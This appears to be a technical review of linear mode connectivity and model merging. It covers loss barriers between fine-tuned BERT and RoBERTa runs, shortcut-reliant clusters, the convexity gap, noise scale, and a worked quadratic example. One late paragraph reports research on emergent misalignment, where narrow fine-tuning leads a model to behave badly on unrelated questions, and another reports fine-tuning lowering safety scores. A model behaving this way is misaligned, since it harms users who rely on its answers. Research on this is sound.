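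Copies of the pretrained network that saw the data in different orders were well connected, whether they had trained for 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 steps. They generally stayed connected even when different random noise was added to each copy's pretrained weights before training. Qin and colleagues also trained two copies on separate halves of the MNLI training data, and these were connected too. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same result with MNIST networks, but Qin and colleagues used a larger model and a harder task.

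The result depended on training all the weights. Some copies were trained only through adapters, which are small new modules inserted into a network whose other weights stay fixed. When the adapters started from different random weights, performance dropped sharply in the middle of the line between the copies, even though the copies shared all their pretrained weights.

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, studied the whole region around a set of fine-tuned models rather than only pairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36 English text classification datasets, with several random seeds each, and grouped the resulting models by the direction of their task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights). Models trained on similar data had moved in similar directions. The groups matched the fine-tuning dataset with 98%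 accuracy and broader families, such as sentiment or topic, with 90% accuracy.

They then measured the loss at points between the models. To compare models with different heads, they first froze each network's encoder and trained a new head on the target dataset. Along the line between two models fine-tuned on MNLI, the loss was no higher than at the ends. The same was true between models trained on two different inference datasets when the loss was averaged over the family of inference datasets. They also sampled random weighted averages of several models, which beat the fine-tuned MNLI models in 88% of comparisons on MNLI.

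When Gueta and colleagues extended the line between the two fine-tuned models beyond them, the loss soon rose steeply. This agrees with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned networks lie near the edge of their basin.

Gueta and colleagues also interpolated between models trained on MNLI and models trained on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The average loss over 12 varied datasets was lower between the models than at either end. This is weak evidence that the averaged model kept both skills, because they trained a new head for every dataset and neither model had trained on ten of the datasets. The averaged encoder could do better on average across the datasets and still be worse than each original model at the task that model was trained on.

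All these models started from the same pretrained weights, and the connection disappears without that shared start. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports a test that mixed the weights of DistilGPT-2, a small language model, with those of a model of identical architecture pretrained separately on other text. The mixtures failed at basic language tasks.

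### Recent evidence from larger models

More recent studies cover models with billions of weights. Language model companies usually release a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the loss on Wikipedia text at every tenth of the way from the specialized version of a model to its base. The relative change in the table is the size of the change to the weights divided by the size of the base weights, averaged over the model's layers. Losses are in nats, the usual unit of cross-entropy.

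| Specialized version, compared with its base | Relative change in weights | Largest rise in loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.006 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.015 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.045 | none |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.156 | about 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Coder and Math | 0.30 or more | 6.7 to 7.8 |

In the first three rows, the loss fell steadily from the instruct model to the base. The Coder and Math models began from a Qwen base model, but after long further pretraining on code or mathematics they were far outside its basin, so a shared start was not enough to keep them connected.

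Each figure is a rise above the loss of the specialized model, not above the average of the two endpoints or the straight line between their losses, so part of it may reflect a higher loss at the other endpoint. Wang describes interpolating only the model's main blocks, and a mismatch with the layers before and after them could add to the loss. The loss is measured on Wikipedia text, which instruction training does not aim to predict. The test compares a base model with a model fine-tuned from it, not two fine-tuned versions with each other.

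*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained language models separately with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The models were trained on a sequence of tasks, and after each task the paper tested three mixtures of the two models' weights. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and the mixtures often matched or beat both. This suggests that the two methods ended in the same basin, although testing only three mixtures could miss a narrow barrier, and accuracy can hold steady while loss rises.

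### What moves a run out of the basin

The learning rate has the clearest effect. In the model soup experiments, barriers appeared mainly between runs with high learning rates. Very long training can also break the connection, but the number of steps is a poor predictor of whether it will. Qin and colleagues found that T5 copies trained for the same length of time stayed connected at every length they tried. When one copy trained longer than the other, the connection weakened and the distance between them grew.

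Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested long training more directly in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa on biomedical papers for up to 12,500 steps, then fine-tuned the original and updated models to classify relations between chemicals and proteins. Performance dipped only slightly at the midpoint between the two models' weights, and the dip hardly changed with the amount of extra pretraining. The drop was large for a RoBERTa model pretrained separately from scratch. The team then continued pretraining on Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. The dip was larger for the model taken after the reviews than for the one taken after all four kinds of text, so the kind of text mattered more than the number of steps.

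This seems to conflict with Wang's results, where continued pretraining broke the connection completely, but differences between the studies could explain it. Both RoBERTa endpoints had been fine-tuned on one shared task, while the Qwen models had not, and the Qwen specialists had moved far from their base model. Wang warns that the broken connection could also be specific to the Qwen family.

The amount of pretraining before the split also matters. In their earlier study, Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, saved it at various points, and fine-tuned two copies of each saved version on MNLI. The drop between the copies shrank as pretraining went on, and was gone for versions with more than 6,250 steps, about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT. Frankle and colleagues' small image networks became stable after a similar share of their training. However, Kwok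 and colleagues found language models that became less stable with more pretraining.

Qin and colleagues used the same checkpoints to test how pretraining affects connectivity between different tasks. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and another on SST-2, then tested models along the line between the two on both tasks. Each fine-tuned model was close to guessing on the other's task, so in that sense the two were never connected. But with more pretraining, the stretch of the line where models did well on both tasks became wider. After 60,000 pretraining steps, no model on the line did badly on both.

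Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints. Starting from epoch 10 gave the full benefit on Quickdraw, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with later checkpoints up to about epoch 60. They took this to mean that the network enters its final basin before pretraining ends. The evidence is indirect, because in this test they measured accuracy and training speed, not barriers between runs.

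### The effective noise scale

Learning rate, batch size and several other settings all change the amount of randomness in training. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, which they revised in 2026, combined them into one quantity, the effective noise scale:

S = η / (B·(1 − μ)) × tr Σ

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and μ the momentum, which is the fraction of the previous update that carries over into the next one. The last factor, tr Σ, is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, and it depends on the data and on data augmentation. When those stay the same, only the first factor matters. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and μ = 0.9 it is about 0.008. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Unlike the estimate that Hepburn and colleagues used, it includes momentum.

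In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs at a constant learning rate and saved it every 20 epochs. From each saved version they trained two copies for 30 more epochs with a falling learning rate, then averaged them. Most pairs had shared far more than 30 epochs of training, so it is not surprising that a barrier was rarely an issue. These experiments measured how much better the average is than a single network, not whether a barrier separates the copies. In an appendix, they kept the total length of training fixed and changed the time of the split. They found a barrier between the copies when the split was early and a valley when it was late.

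Changing the learning rate and batch size separately gave results that looked contradictory. A higher learning rate reduced the gain from averaging at a batch size of 16 but increased it at 128 or 256. The curves lined up when plotted against the effective noise scale. The gain was small at low noise, rose to a peak, and fell again when the noise was too strong. The same curve appeared for another architecture, DenseNet-121, in 1,220 merged networks on a dataset of small ImageNet images.

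Low noise leaves the two copies so similar that averaging them adds little. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, networks trained at learning rates of 0.2 and 0.01 both reached about 75% accuracy, but averaging added 1.2 points at the higher rate and 0.2 at the lower. The two copies also computed less similar features at higher noise. Higher learning rates led to sharper minima, as measured by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, so flatter minima don't seem to explain the larger gain.

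Weight decay had a similar effect on merging, but only in networks with normalization layers. In these networks, multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't change the output. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, so an update of a given size has less and less effect. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing, which keeps the noise high.

The researchers then tested runs that shared only their pretrained weights. They fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with three seeds for each rate. The gain from averaging rose with the learning rate and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the networks trained at the highest rate were the worst individually, and the best average came from a moderate rate of 3·10⁻⁵. Wortsman and colleagues had also found moderate rates best, although in their runs a high rate could produce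 a barrier. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and different datasets, so the rate at which averaging starts to fail probably depends on the model and the task.

Zhang and colleagues also studied task vectors, which task arithmetic adds to a base model to combine skills. Adding half of each of two task vectors to the pretrained weights gives the average of the two fine-tuned networks, so scaling the vectors tests how the loss behaves around that average. Using ConvNeXt, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, they found that higher learning rates gave a larger gain and made the result less sensitive to the scale, until training became unstable. When the base was instead a checkpoint from earlier training on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates made the result more sensitive.

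The same limit appeared with two different tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on two sets of satellite images with different labels, then added the task vectors. Merging worked best when both networks had trained at the same moderate learning rate. Averaged over the two tasks, the merged network then reached 85.9% of the accuracy of the network fine-tuned for each task. Networks trained at 10⁻⁴ merged badly with all the others.

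## When runs on the same task end up disconnected

Two networks with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data can still have a barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barriers between fine-tuned image classifiers. But in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared many copies of BERT fine-tuned as text classifiers and found large barriers between some of them.

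The experiments used three tasks. In MNLI the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QQP whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and in CoLA whether an English sentence is grammatical. There were 100 runs each for MNLI and QQP, and 48 for CoLA. Runs on the same task started from the same pretrained weights, used the same data and settings, and differed only in their random seed. The seed set the order of the training data and, for MNLI and QQP only, the initial weights of the new output head.

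### A test for shortcuts

A network can do well on MNLI by using a shortcut. Sentences with the same words often do follow from one another, so the network can answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails on a pair such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". HANS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that exposes three shortcuts of this kind:

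- Word overlap: the second sentence uses only words from the first, as in the example above.
- Subsequence: the second sentence is a run of consecutive words from the first. "The dog near the child barked" does not imply "The child barked".
- Constituent: the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the train is late, we will miss dinner" does not imply "The train is late".

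Juneja and colleagues scored the networks on sentence pairs where the second does not follow from the first. A network that always uses the shortcut scores 0% on these, and one that guesses between "follows" and "does not follow" scores 50%.

They first compared the five MNLI runs with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap pairs to the five with the lowest. Runs within each group were linearly connected on ordinary MNLI data. There was a barrier between the groups on the same data, even though none of it was designed to distinguish them.

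### The convexity gap

To extend this to all the runs, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of how disconnected any two of them were. The chord formula can miss a bump in the middle of a valley. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The curve never rises above the chord at 0.50, so the barrier is 0. But between the second point and the fourth there is a bump of 0.15. The convexity gap catches it by looking for the largest barrier on any part of the line:

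gap(W₁, W₂) = max over γ and β of barrier(W(γ), W(β)), with γ and β between 0 and 1

Here W(γ) and W(β) are two points on the line between W₁ and W₂, and the barrier is the chord barrier between them. The measure suits fine-tuned networks because the loss often dips in the middle of the line between two such networks, and this dip can hide a bump.

Juneja and colleagues also define a basin differently from Neyshabur and colleagues, who required a nearly flat floor with walls around it. Under the new definition, a convex region is an ε-convex basin if the loss of any weighted average of networks in it is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. No pair of networks in such a basin has a convexity gap above ε. But small gaps between every pair don't guarantee a basin, since the joint average of three networks can still have a high loss. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the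 loss over the plane through three runs from the same group, they found a small barrier in the middle. Testing pairs is therefore not quite enough for averaging three or more networks.

To compute the gap between each pair of runs, the team measured the loss on 512 examples at 11 points along the line between them. They then applied spectral clustering, which groups items that are close to each other and far from the rest, and found two clusters for each task. The table shows each cluster's average score on ordinary data and on a harder diagnostic set. For QQP the diagnostic set is PAWS-QQP, which contains question pairs with reordered words, and for CoLA it is sentences from other linguistics papers.

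| Task and measure | Larger cluster, ordinary data | Smaller cluster, ordinary data | Larger cluster, diagnostic set | Smaller cluster, diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with the true labels | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI cluster had 12 of the 100 runs. Its runs were only half a point worse on ordinary data, but on the word-overlap pairs all 12 were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the average of the larger cluster. A run's position between the two clusters predicted its accuracy on these pairs. The correlation was −0.65 with 256 examples per line and stronger with the full 512. Using the ordinary chord barrier instead of the convexity gap gave a correlation of only −0.49. Sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises in the worst nearby direction,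 was a poor predictor.

However, the runs in the larger cluster tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, where the shortcut requires a network to recognize grammatical units. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster had learned some syntax and a bad rule based on it, while the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Accuracy on the constituent pairs also fell as accuracy on ordinary MNLI data rose, which suggests that the networks that avoided this shortcut did so because they had not learned the syntax behind it.

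The phrase "generalization strategies" overstates the evidence. Even the larger cluster scored only 30.1% on the word-overlap pairs, well below chance, so most of its networks still relied heavily on word overlap. On QQP, the clusters differed by only about 0.01 on the diagnostic set, less than in ordinary performance. The researchers acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single run, which beat the average of the others on the diagnostic set.

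These numbers also help explain why other studies saw no barriers. With clusters of 88 and 12, two randomly chosen MNLI runs fall in different clusters about 21% of the time, so a researcher who trained a single pair would probably find them connected. Qin and colleagues, for example, found T5 copies connected on MNLI. T5 may have only one basin, or the copies may have landed in the same basin by chance.

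### Whether more training would reunite the runs

To test whether the shortcut runs just needed more time, Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps between the QQP runs at three stages of fine-tuning. With more training, some shortcut runs close to the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the larger one, but runs near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. The researchers suggest that it may be possible to tell early in training which rule a network will end up with. Gaps in the training loss also predicted accuracy on HANS, so the split could be noticed without a special test set.

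Changing the start of fine-tuning did help. In one experiment, the team first trained only the new output head, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then trained the whole network. The gaps became much smaller and the two-cluster pattern disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. Training a linear head on frozen features is a convex problem, so each run should arrive at much the same head before the other weights start to change. Georgakilas and colleagues' DINOv2 networks also averaged much better when the heads were trained first.

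However, Kwok and colleagues found barriers when they repeated their test of small disturbances on BERT copies with identical heads, so different random heads are not necessary for a barrier. They also looked for a way to reorder the neurons of their fine-tuned language and image transformers to match, but found none that helped. Juneja and colleagues got the same result when they aligned neurons across their runs. A better search might find a useful reordering, but a difference in neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers in BERT.

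### RoBERTa and longer pretraining

In an appendix, Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different training settings and objective. They found no clear clusters, and the networks did much better on the word-overlap pairs. The researchers infer that the split in BERT may be a sign that a model could still benefit from more pretraining.

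The RoBERTa runs did not fall into two groups, but the convexity gaps among them were about as large as those among the BERT runs, so the lack of clusters doesn't mean they are all connected. This need not contradict Gueta and colleagues, who found no rise in loss above the endpoints on the line between two RoBERTa models on MNLI, because a convexity gap can exist without such a rise. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in more than the length of pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference removed the clusters.

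The direct evidence on how the amount of pretraining affects connectivity is mixed. Longer pretraining removed the drop between Qin and colleagues' RoBERTa copies. Kwok and colleagues tested versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining on five text tasks, and on two of them the fully pretrained version had the largest barriers. On one of those two, QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy after fine-tuning still rose with pretraining, from 84% to 91%.

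Kwok and colleagues saw something similar in other models. Longer pretraining could make OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They had no intermediate versions of the image transformers, so they compared two models of the same size, both pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. One had then trained further on the standard version, and its barriers were about ten times as large. They suspect, but did not test, that these models had overfitted to their pretraining data, which would make them brittle when fine-tuned.

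### Barriers between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version

Juneja and colleagues had to infer from test scores what their networks relied on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built the alternative rule into the training data. They made one dataset by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a position that depended on the class. A network could then identify a ship from either the picture or the position of the box. Networks tend to learn the simpler cue, so this one mostly learned to use the box.

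They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images, some or all of which had boxes, then fine-tuned them on the same kind of images without boxes. After reordering neurons to match, they plotted accuracy along the line between each pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. To find out what each network relied on, they used counterfactual images, which change one feature and leave the rest alone. In these images, they removed the box, moved it to a random place, or kept it and replaced the picture with one from another class. A network that stays accurate when the box moves does not depend on the box.

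On images with boxes, there was no barrier after fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, as long as only some of the pretraining images had boxes. The two networks then responded to the counterfactual images in much the same way, so fine-tuning had left the reliance on the box in place. A barrier appeared in two cases:

- Fine-tuning had a large learning rate. The fine-tuned network then ignored the box, unlike the pretrained one.
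- Every pretraining image had a box, so the cue predicted the label perfectly. A barrier then appeared even at a small learning rate. The pretrained network had learned to ignore the picture itself, so fine-tuning had no useful features to build on and had to learn new ones.

This experiment compares a network with an earlier version of itself that had trained on different data, while the BERT runs were siblings trained on the same data. It shows that a barrier can accompany a change in the features a network uses, but not how often random seeds alone would cause such a change.

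### Creating a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues used this finding to design connectivity-based fine-tuning, which pushes a network away from the region where it depends on the cue. The method needs a small clean dataset without the cue, and it minimizes the sum of three terms:

loss = (error on clean images) + (barrier term) + (invariance term)/K, where K is the number of classes

For the barrier term, the method picks random points on the line between the current network and the original one, measures the cross-entropy loss at each point on images with the cue, and penalizes the loss's distance from 1. This raises the loss along the line but keeps it from growing without limit. The invariance term makes the network's average features for each class similar with and without the cue.

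They tested it with 2,500 clean images, after pretraining on 47,500 others. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks pretrained with boxes on 70% of the images. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a high score means the network relies on the box and not the picture.

| Dataset and method | No box | Box in a random place | Picture swapped, box kept |
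|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate | 74.9 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, head first, then the whole network | 69.6 | 18.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate | 38.2 | 10.5 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, head first, then the whole network | 31.1 | 9.9 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based fine-tuning | 38.5 | 34.7 | 21.2 |

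After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean images but still followed the box on most of the swapped ones, so testing only on clean images would have missed the problem. Connectivity-based fine-tuning removed the dependence on the box almost completely on CIFAR-10. Some dependence remained on CIFAR-100, where the network matched the box 21.2% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

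The barrier term mattered most on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network followed the box on 88.9% of swapped images instead of 21.2%. On CIFAR-10, removing it raised the rate only from 8.6% to 18.6%. Removing the invariance term caused a different problem on a third dataset, where the cue was a picture of clothing joined to the photograph. In one setting, accuracy was 71.3% without the cue and 20.1% with it, because the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. A barrier alone therefore changes the network's behaviour, but not necessarily in the way one wants.

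### Whether a barrier implies different behaviour

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks must rely on different features. Their experiments fit this, but their proof concerns the opposite direction. They prove that two networks with one hidden layer can't be connected if they rely on features of different complexity, which doesn't rule out a barrier between two networks that use the same features.

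The argument is roughly this. Each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network's output is the average over its neurons. Suppose two networks fit the training data exactly, and so does every network on the line between them. Then the output for each example is constant along the line. Each neuron's output is convex along the line, so the average can be constant only if no neuron switches on or off. Connected networks must therefore have the same neurons active for each example. If one network relies on a feature that one threshold can detect and the other on a feature that needs several, their neurons are active on different shares of the examples, so no reordering of neurons will make the two networks match.

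Because of symmetries, two networks that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the line between a trained network and a copy with reordered neurons tends to have a high barrier. Rescaling the weights can also create one. In the toy network with output v·u·x, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give x, but their average gives about 25.5x. Larger scales make this error arbitrarily large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of multi-layer networks.

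Lubana and colleagues leave out rescaled copies of a network because ordinary training rarely reaches them. Copies with reordered neurons also seem rare when fine-tuning from a shared start, since attempts to align neurons in BERT have failed. A barrier between two such runs is therefore reasonable evidence that they behave differently, but the counterfactual test is needed to confirm it.

### Connected networks that still behave differently

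It is less safe to infer that connected runs behave the same way. Within the larger cluster of MNLI runs, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs averaged 30.1% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so runs in the same cluster differed widely in how much they relied on the shortcut. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still had measurably different features in their last layers.

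*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging methods for a model that makes decisions in one pass, compared two copies fine-tuned from the same released weights on the same data but with different seeds. The barrier between them was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, but they disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The average of their weights disagreed with one copy on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%, so the answers changed gradually along the line between them. This is about what one would expect if the two copies were near each other in one basin but computed different functions.

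Lubana and colleagues accept that networks with different features can be connected in principle. In a linear model, for example, the average of any two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two rely on different inputs. But Lubana and colleagues argue that connections between networks with different features should be rare in practice, because training tends to pick up all equally complex features that predict the label.

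Curved low-loss paths give even less assurance that the networks along them behave alike. Juneja and colleagues joined a shortcut network to a better one with a curve along which the ordinary MNLI loss stayed almost constant. Networks further along the curve did poorly on the word-overlap pairs, even though the curve ended at a network that did well. For large language models, *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise finds that networks along continuous low-loss paths compute varied functions. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each layer.

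### Evidence from more recent language models

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) supports the link between connection and shared behaviour. It compares adapters trained on the same task in English and in another language. For question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the English adapter worked in the other language and the two adapters were linearly connected. For mathematics, neither was true. This is not evidence that random seeds split large models, because the paired adapters had trained on different languages. The mathematics result also needs some care, because if the English adapter does badly in the other language, the endpoints have unequal scores and the size of the barrier depends on the formula used to measure it.

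Other studies have found differences between seeds without measuring barriers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each pair of model and dataset, differing only in seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on a test of harmful answers. We can't tell from this whether the runs were in separate basins, because the spread within one BERT cluster was also large.

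Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow data to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to try to reach a different minimum, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that one solution dominated, although a search over schedules could miss a rare cluster like the 12 BERT runs.

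Larger models may be less likely to end up with disconnected runs. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models tolerate random changes to their weights, up to a certain magnitude, without losing performance, and conjectures that ordinary fine-tuning within this range preserves a model's existing abilities. But robustness to random changes is only weak evidence that two particular runs are connected, since training does not move weights in random directions. Two runs could also keep their old abilities but learn different rules for the new task.

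## Why averaging two specialists can lose both skills

The BERT runs separated by loss barriers had trained for the same objective. Two specialists for different tasks can give a bad average even without a barrier, because each has moved its weights to suit its own task and the average may suit neither. This is easiest to see if we replace each task's real loss with the simplest surface that has a minimum.

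### Each task's loss as a bowl

Suppose specialist A has weights a, at a minimum of the loss on task A. The slope there is zero, so for small moves the loss depends only on the curvature:

L_A(w) ≈ L_A(a) + ½ (w − a)ᵀ H_A (w − a)

Here H_A is the Hessian of task A's loss at a. If we treat this approximation as exact everywhere, the loss is a bowl with its bottom at a, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Task B's loss is another bowl, with its bottom at b and curvature H_B.

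Let d = b − a be the difference between the specialists. The midpoint of the line is half of d away from a, so its excess over the specialist on task A is

L_A(midpoint) − L_A(a) = ½ (d/2)ᵀ H_A (d/2) = ⅛ dᵀH_A d

On task B the average's excess loss is ⅛ dᵀH_B d. Moving all the way from a to b raises the loss on task A by ½ dᵀH_A d, four times the average's excess on that task. So if the loss is exactly quadratic, the average has a quarter of the excess loss that the specialist for the other task has. That quarter can still be large, because a specialist may do no better than guessing on the other task.

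If each task's loss is a quadratic bowl, there is no barrier between the two specialists. The bowls are convex, like the loss of logistic regression, and so is the mixed loss, because an average of convex functions is convex. A convex loss never rises above the chord between its two endpoints, so the barrier is zero. If each specialist has zero loss on its own task, the mixed loss at the midpoint is exactly half the average of its values at the two specialists.

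The average of two networks trained on different tasks can perform poorly even if each task's loss is a perfect quadratic bowl. For two runs on one task, a barrier shows that a single bowl doesn't describe the loss. If a and b both lay at the bottom of one bowl, dᵀHd would be zero, where d is the difference between their weights and H is the Hessian of the loss, and every network between them would be as good as they are. Singh and colleagues estimate the barrier on one task as ⅛ dᵀHd, but they fit a separate bowl around each end. Both bowls rise towards the middle, so the real loss must curve downward somewhere between the two networks.

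### A worked example

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and pretrained values (0, 0). Fine-tuning on task A moves it to a = (1, 0), and fine-tuning on task B moves it to b = (0, 1). The curvatures are

H_A = diag(10, 0.1) and H_B = diag(0.1, 10)

where diag(10, 0.1) is the matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Task A is a hundred times as sensitive to x as to y, and task B the reverse. With a loss of zero at the bottom of each bowl, the losses are

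L_A = 5(x − 1)² + 0.05y² and L_B = 0.05x² + 5(y − 1)²

| Network | Weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Specialist A | (1, 0) | 0 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Specialist B | (0, 1) | 5.05 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Average of the specialists | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Pretrained plus both task vectors | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint optimum | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.0495 |

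The mixed loss falls from 2.53 at either specialist to 1.26 at their average, so there is no barrier. But the average has lost much of both skills, even though a model with these two weights can do both tasks almost perfectly. Task A requires x to be close to 1, and averaging with specialist B, whose training did not change x, reduces x to 0.5. The same happens to y on task B.

The joint optimum is off the line between the specialists, because x and y add up to 1.98 there and to 1 everywhere on the line. Changing α doesn't help, because the midpoint already has the lowest mixed loss on the line. Adding both task vectors to the pretrained weights, as in task arithmetic, gives a point close to the optimum.

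The sum can also be worse than the average. If both tasks produced the same specialist, (1, 0), the average would be (1, 0) too, but the sum would be (2, 0), with a loss of 5 on task A. Tasks can also conflict outright. Suppose both have curvature diag(10, 0.1), but one has its optimum at x = 1 and the other at x = −1. The average and the sum are then both (0, 0), with a loss of 5 on each task, and no other weights have a lower mixed loss. When the two curvatures are equal, the average is always the joint optimum, so a bad average means that the tasks conflict. When they differ, as in the table, other weights may be much better than the average.

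### Joint solutions in real networks

*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* looks for such points in real networks. Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks, with access to only one task's data at a time. Networks trained this way usually lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on task 1, then trained one copy of it on task 2 alone and another on both tasks together, and continued in the same way up to task 5. One series of tasks used MNIST, with the digits rotated a further 22.5 degrees for each task, and the other used five classes of CIFAR-100 per task.

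The loss on task 1 rose along straight lines from the first solution to every later single-task solution, but stayed low along lines to every joint solution. The same pattern held for the loss on task 2 along lines from the task 2 solution. Successive single-task solutions were therefore not linearly connected, but each was connected to a joint solution reached from the same start.

The loss on task 1 rises between the two single-task solutions, as it would in a bowl-shaped loss landscape. A network that has forgotten task 1 has a high loss on it, so the loss must climb somewhere along the line, and close-up plots in the appendix show it climbing from the first solution to the second. The low loss along the line to the joint solution is more informative, because good performance at both ends doesn't guarantee it. The worked example shows the same pattern. The loss on task A never exceeds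 0.0495 on the line from specialist A to the joint optimum, and the same bound holds for task B on the line from specialist B. The two lines meet at the joint optimum, so they form a bent path between the specialists.

The setting differs from merging in that the second solution began from the first, whereas the specialists in a merge both begin from the pretrained weights. The researchers also made forgetting worse on purpose, with large rotations and untuned training settings, so the size of the effect is not typical.

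The joint solutions kept the first skill even though they were further from the first solution than the single-task solutions were, so distance alone is a poor guide to forgetting. Centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similar two networks' activations are, did not separate the two kinds of solution either.

### Where the bowl picture stops working

If task 1's loss is quadratic around the first solution, moving the weights by d raises that loss by ½ dᵀH₁d, where H₁ is the Hessian at that solution. Forgetting should then come from movement in directions of high curvature. To check this, Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 largest eigenvalues of H₁ on rotated MNIST, along with their eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. About as many eigenvalues as there are classes were clearly larger than the rest.

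They then measured the cosine between each eigenvector and the direction in which the network had moved. After five epochs of training per task, the move to the second single-task solution overlapped clearly with the steepest directions, while the move to the joint solution had cosines near zero with all 50 eigenvectors. This fits the bowl picture, but the near-zero cosines are weak evidence by themselves. In a network with tens of thousands of weights, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to any 50 given directions.

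With 20 epochs per task, the pattern no longer held. Both moves now had little overlap with the steep directions, but the network that had trained only on task 2 still forgot task 1. Its path started in flat directions and the loss on task 1 rose later, so the curvature must have changed along the way. The ½ dᵀH₁d estimate would have missed most of this rise. The researchers conclude that low curvature at the start is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that joint solutions stay inside a region where the quadratic approximation holds. When specialists have trained for a long time, ⅛ dᵀH_A d can therefore greatly underestimate the damage from merging them.

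That region may have room for many tasks. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) proves that if each task's loss is quadratic near its solution, a network can avoid forgetting only by moving in directions that are flat for all earlier tasks. In its measurements, the number of steep directions, combined over all tasks, grows more slowly than the number of tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues found joint solutions connected to the earlier solutions for 20 tasks in a row.

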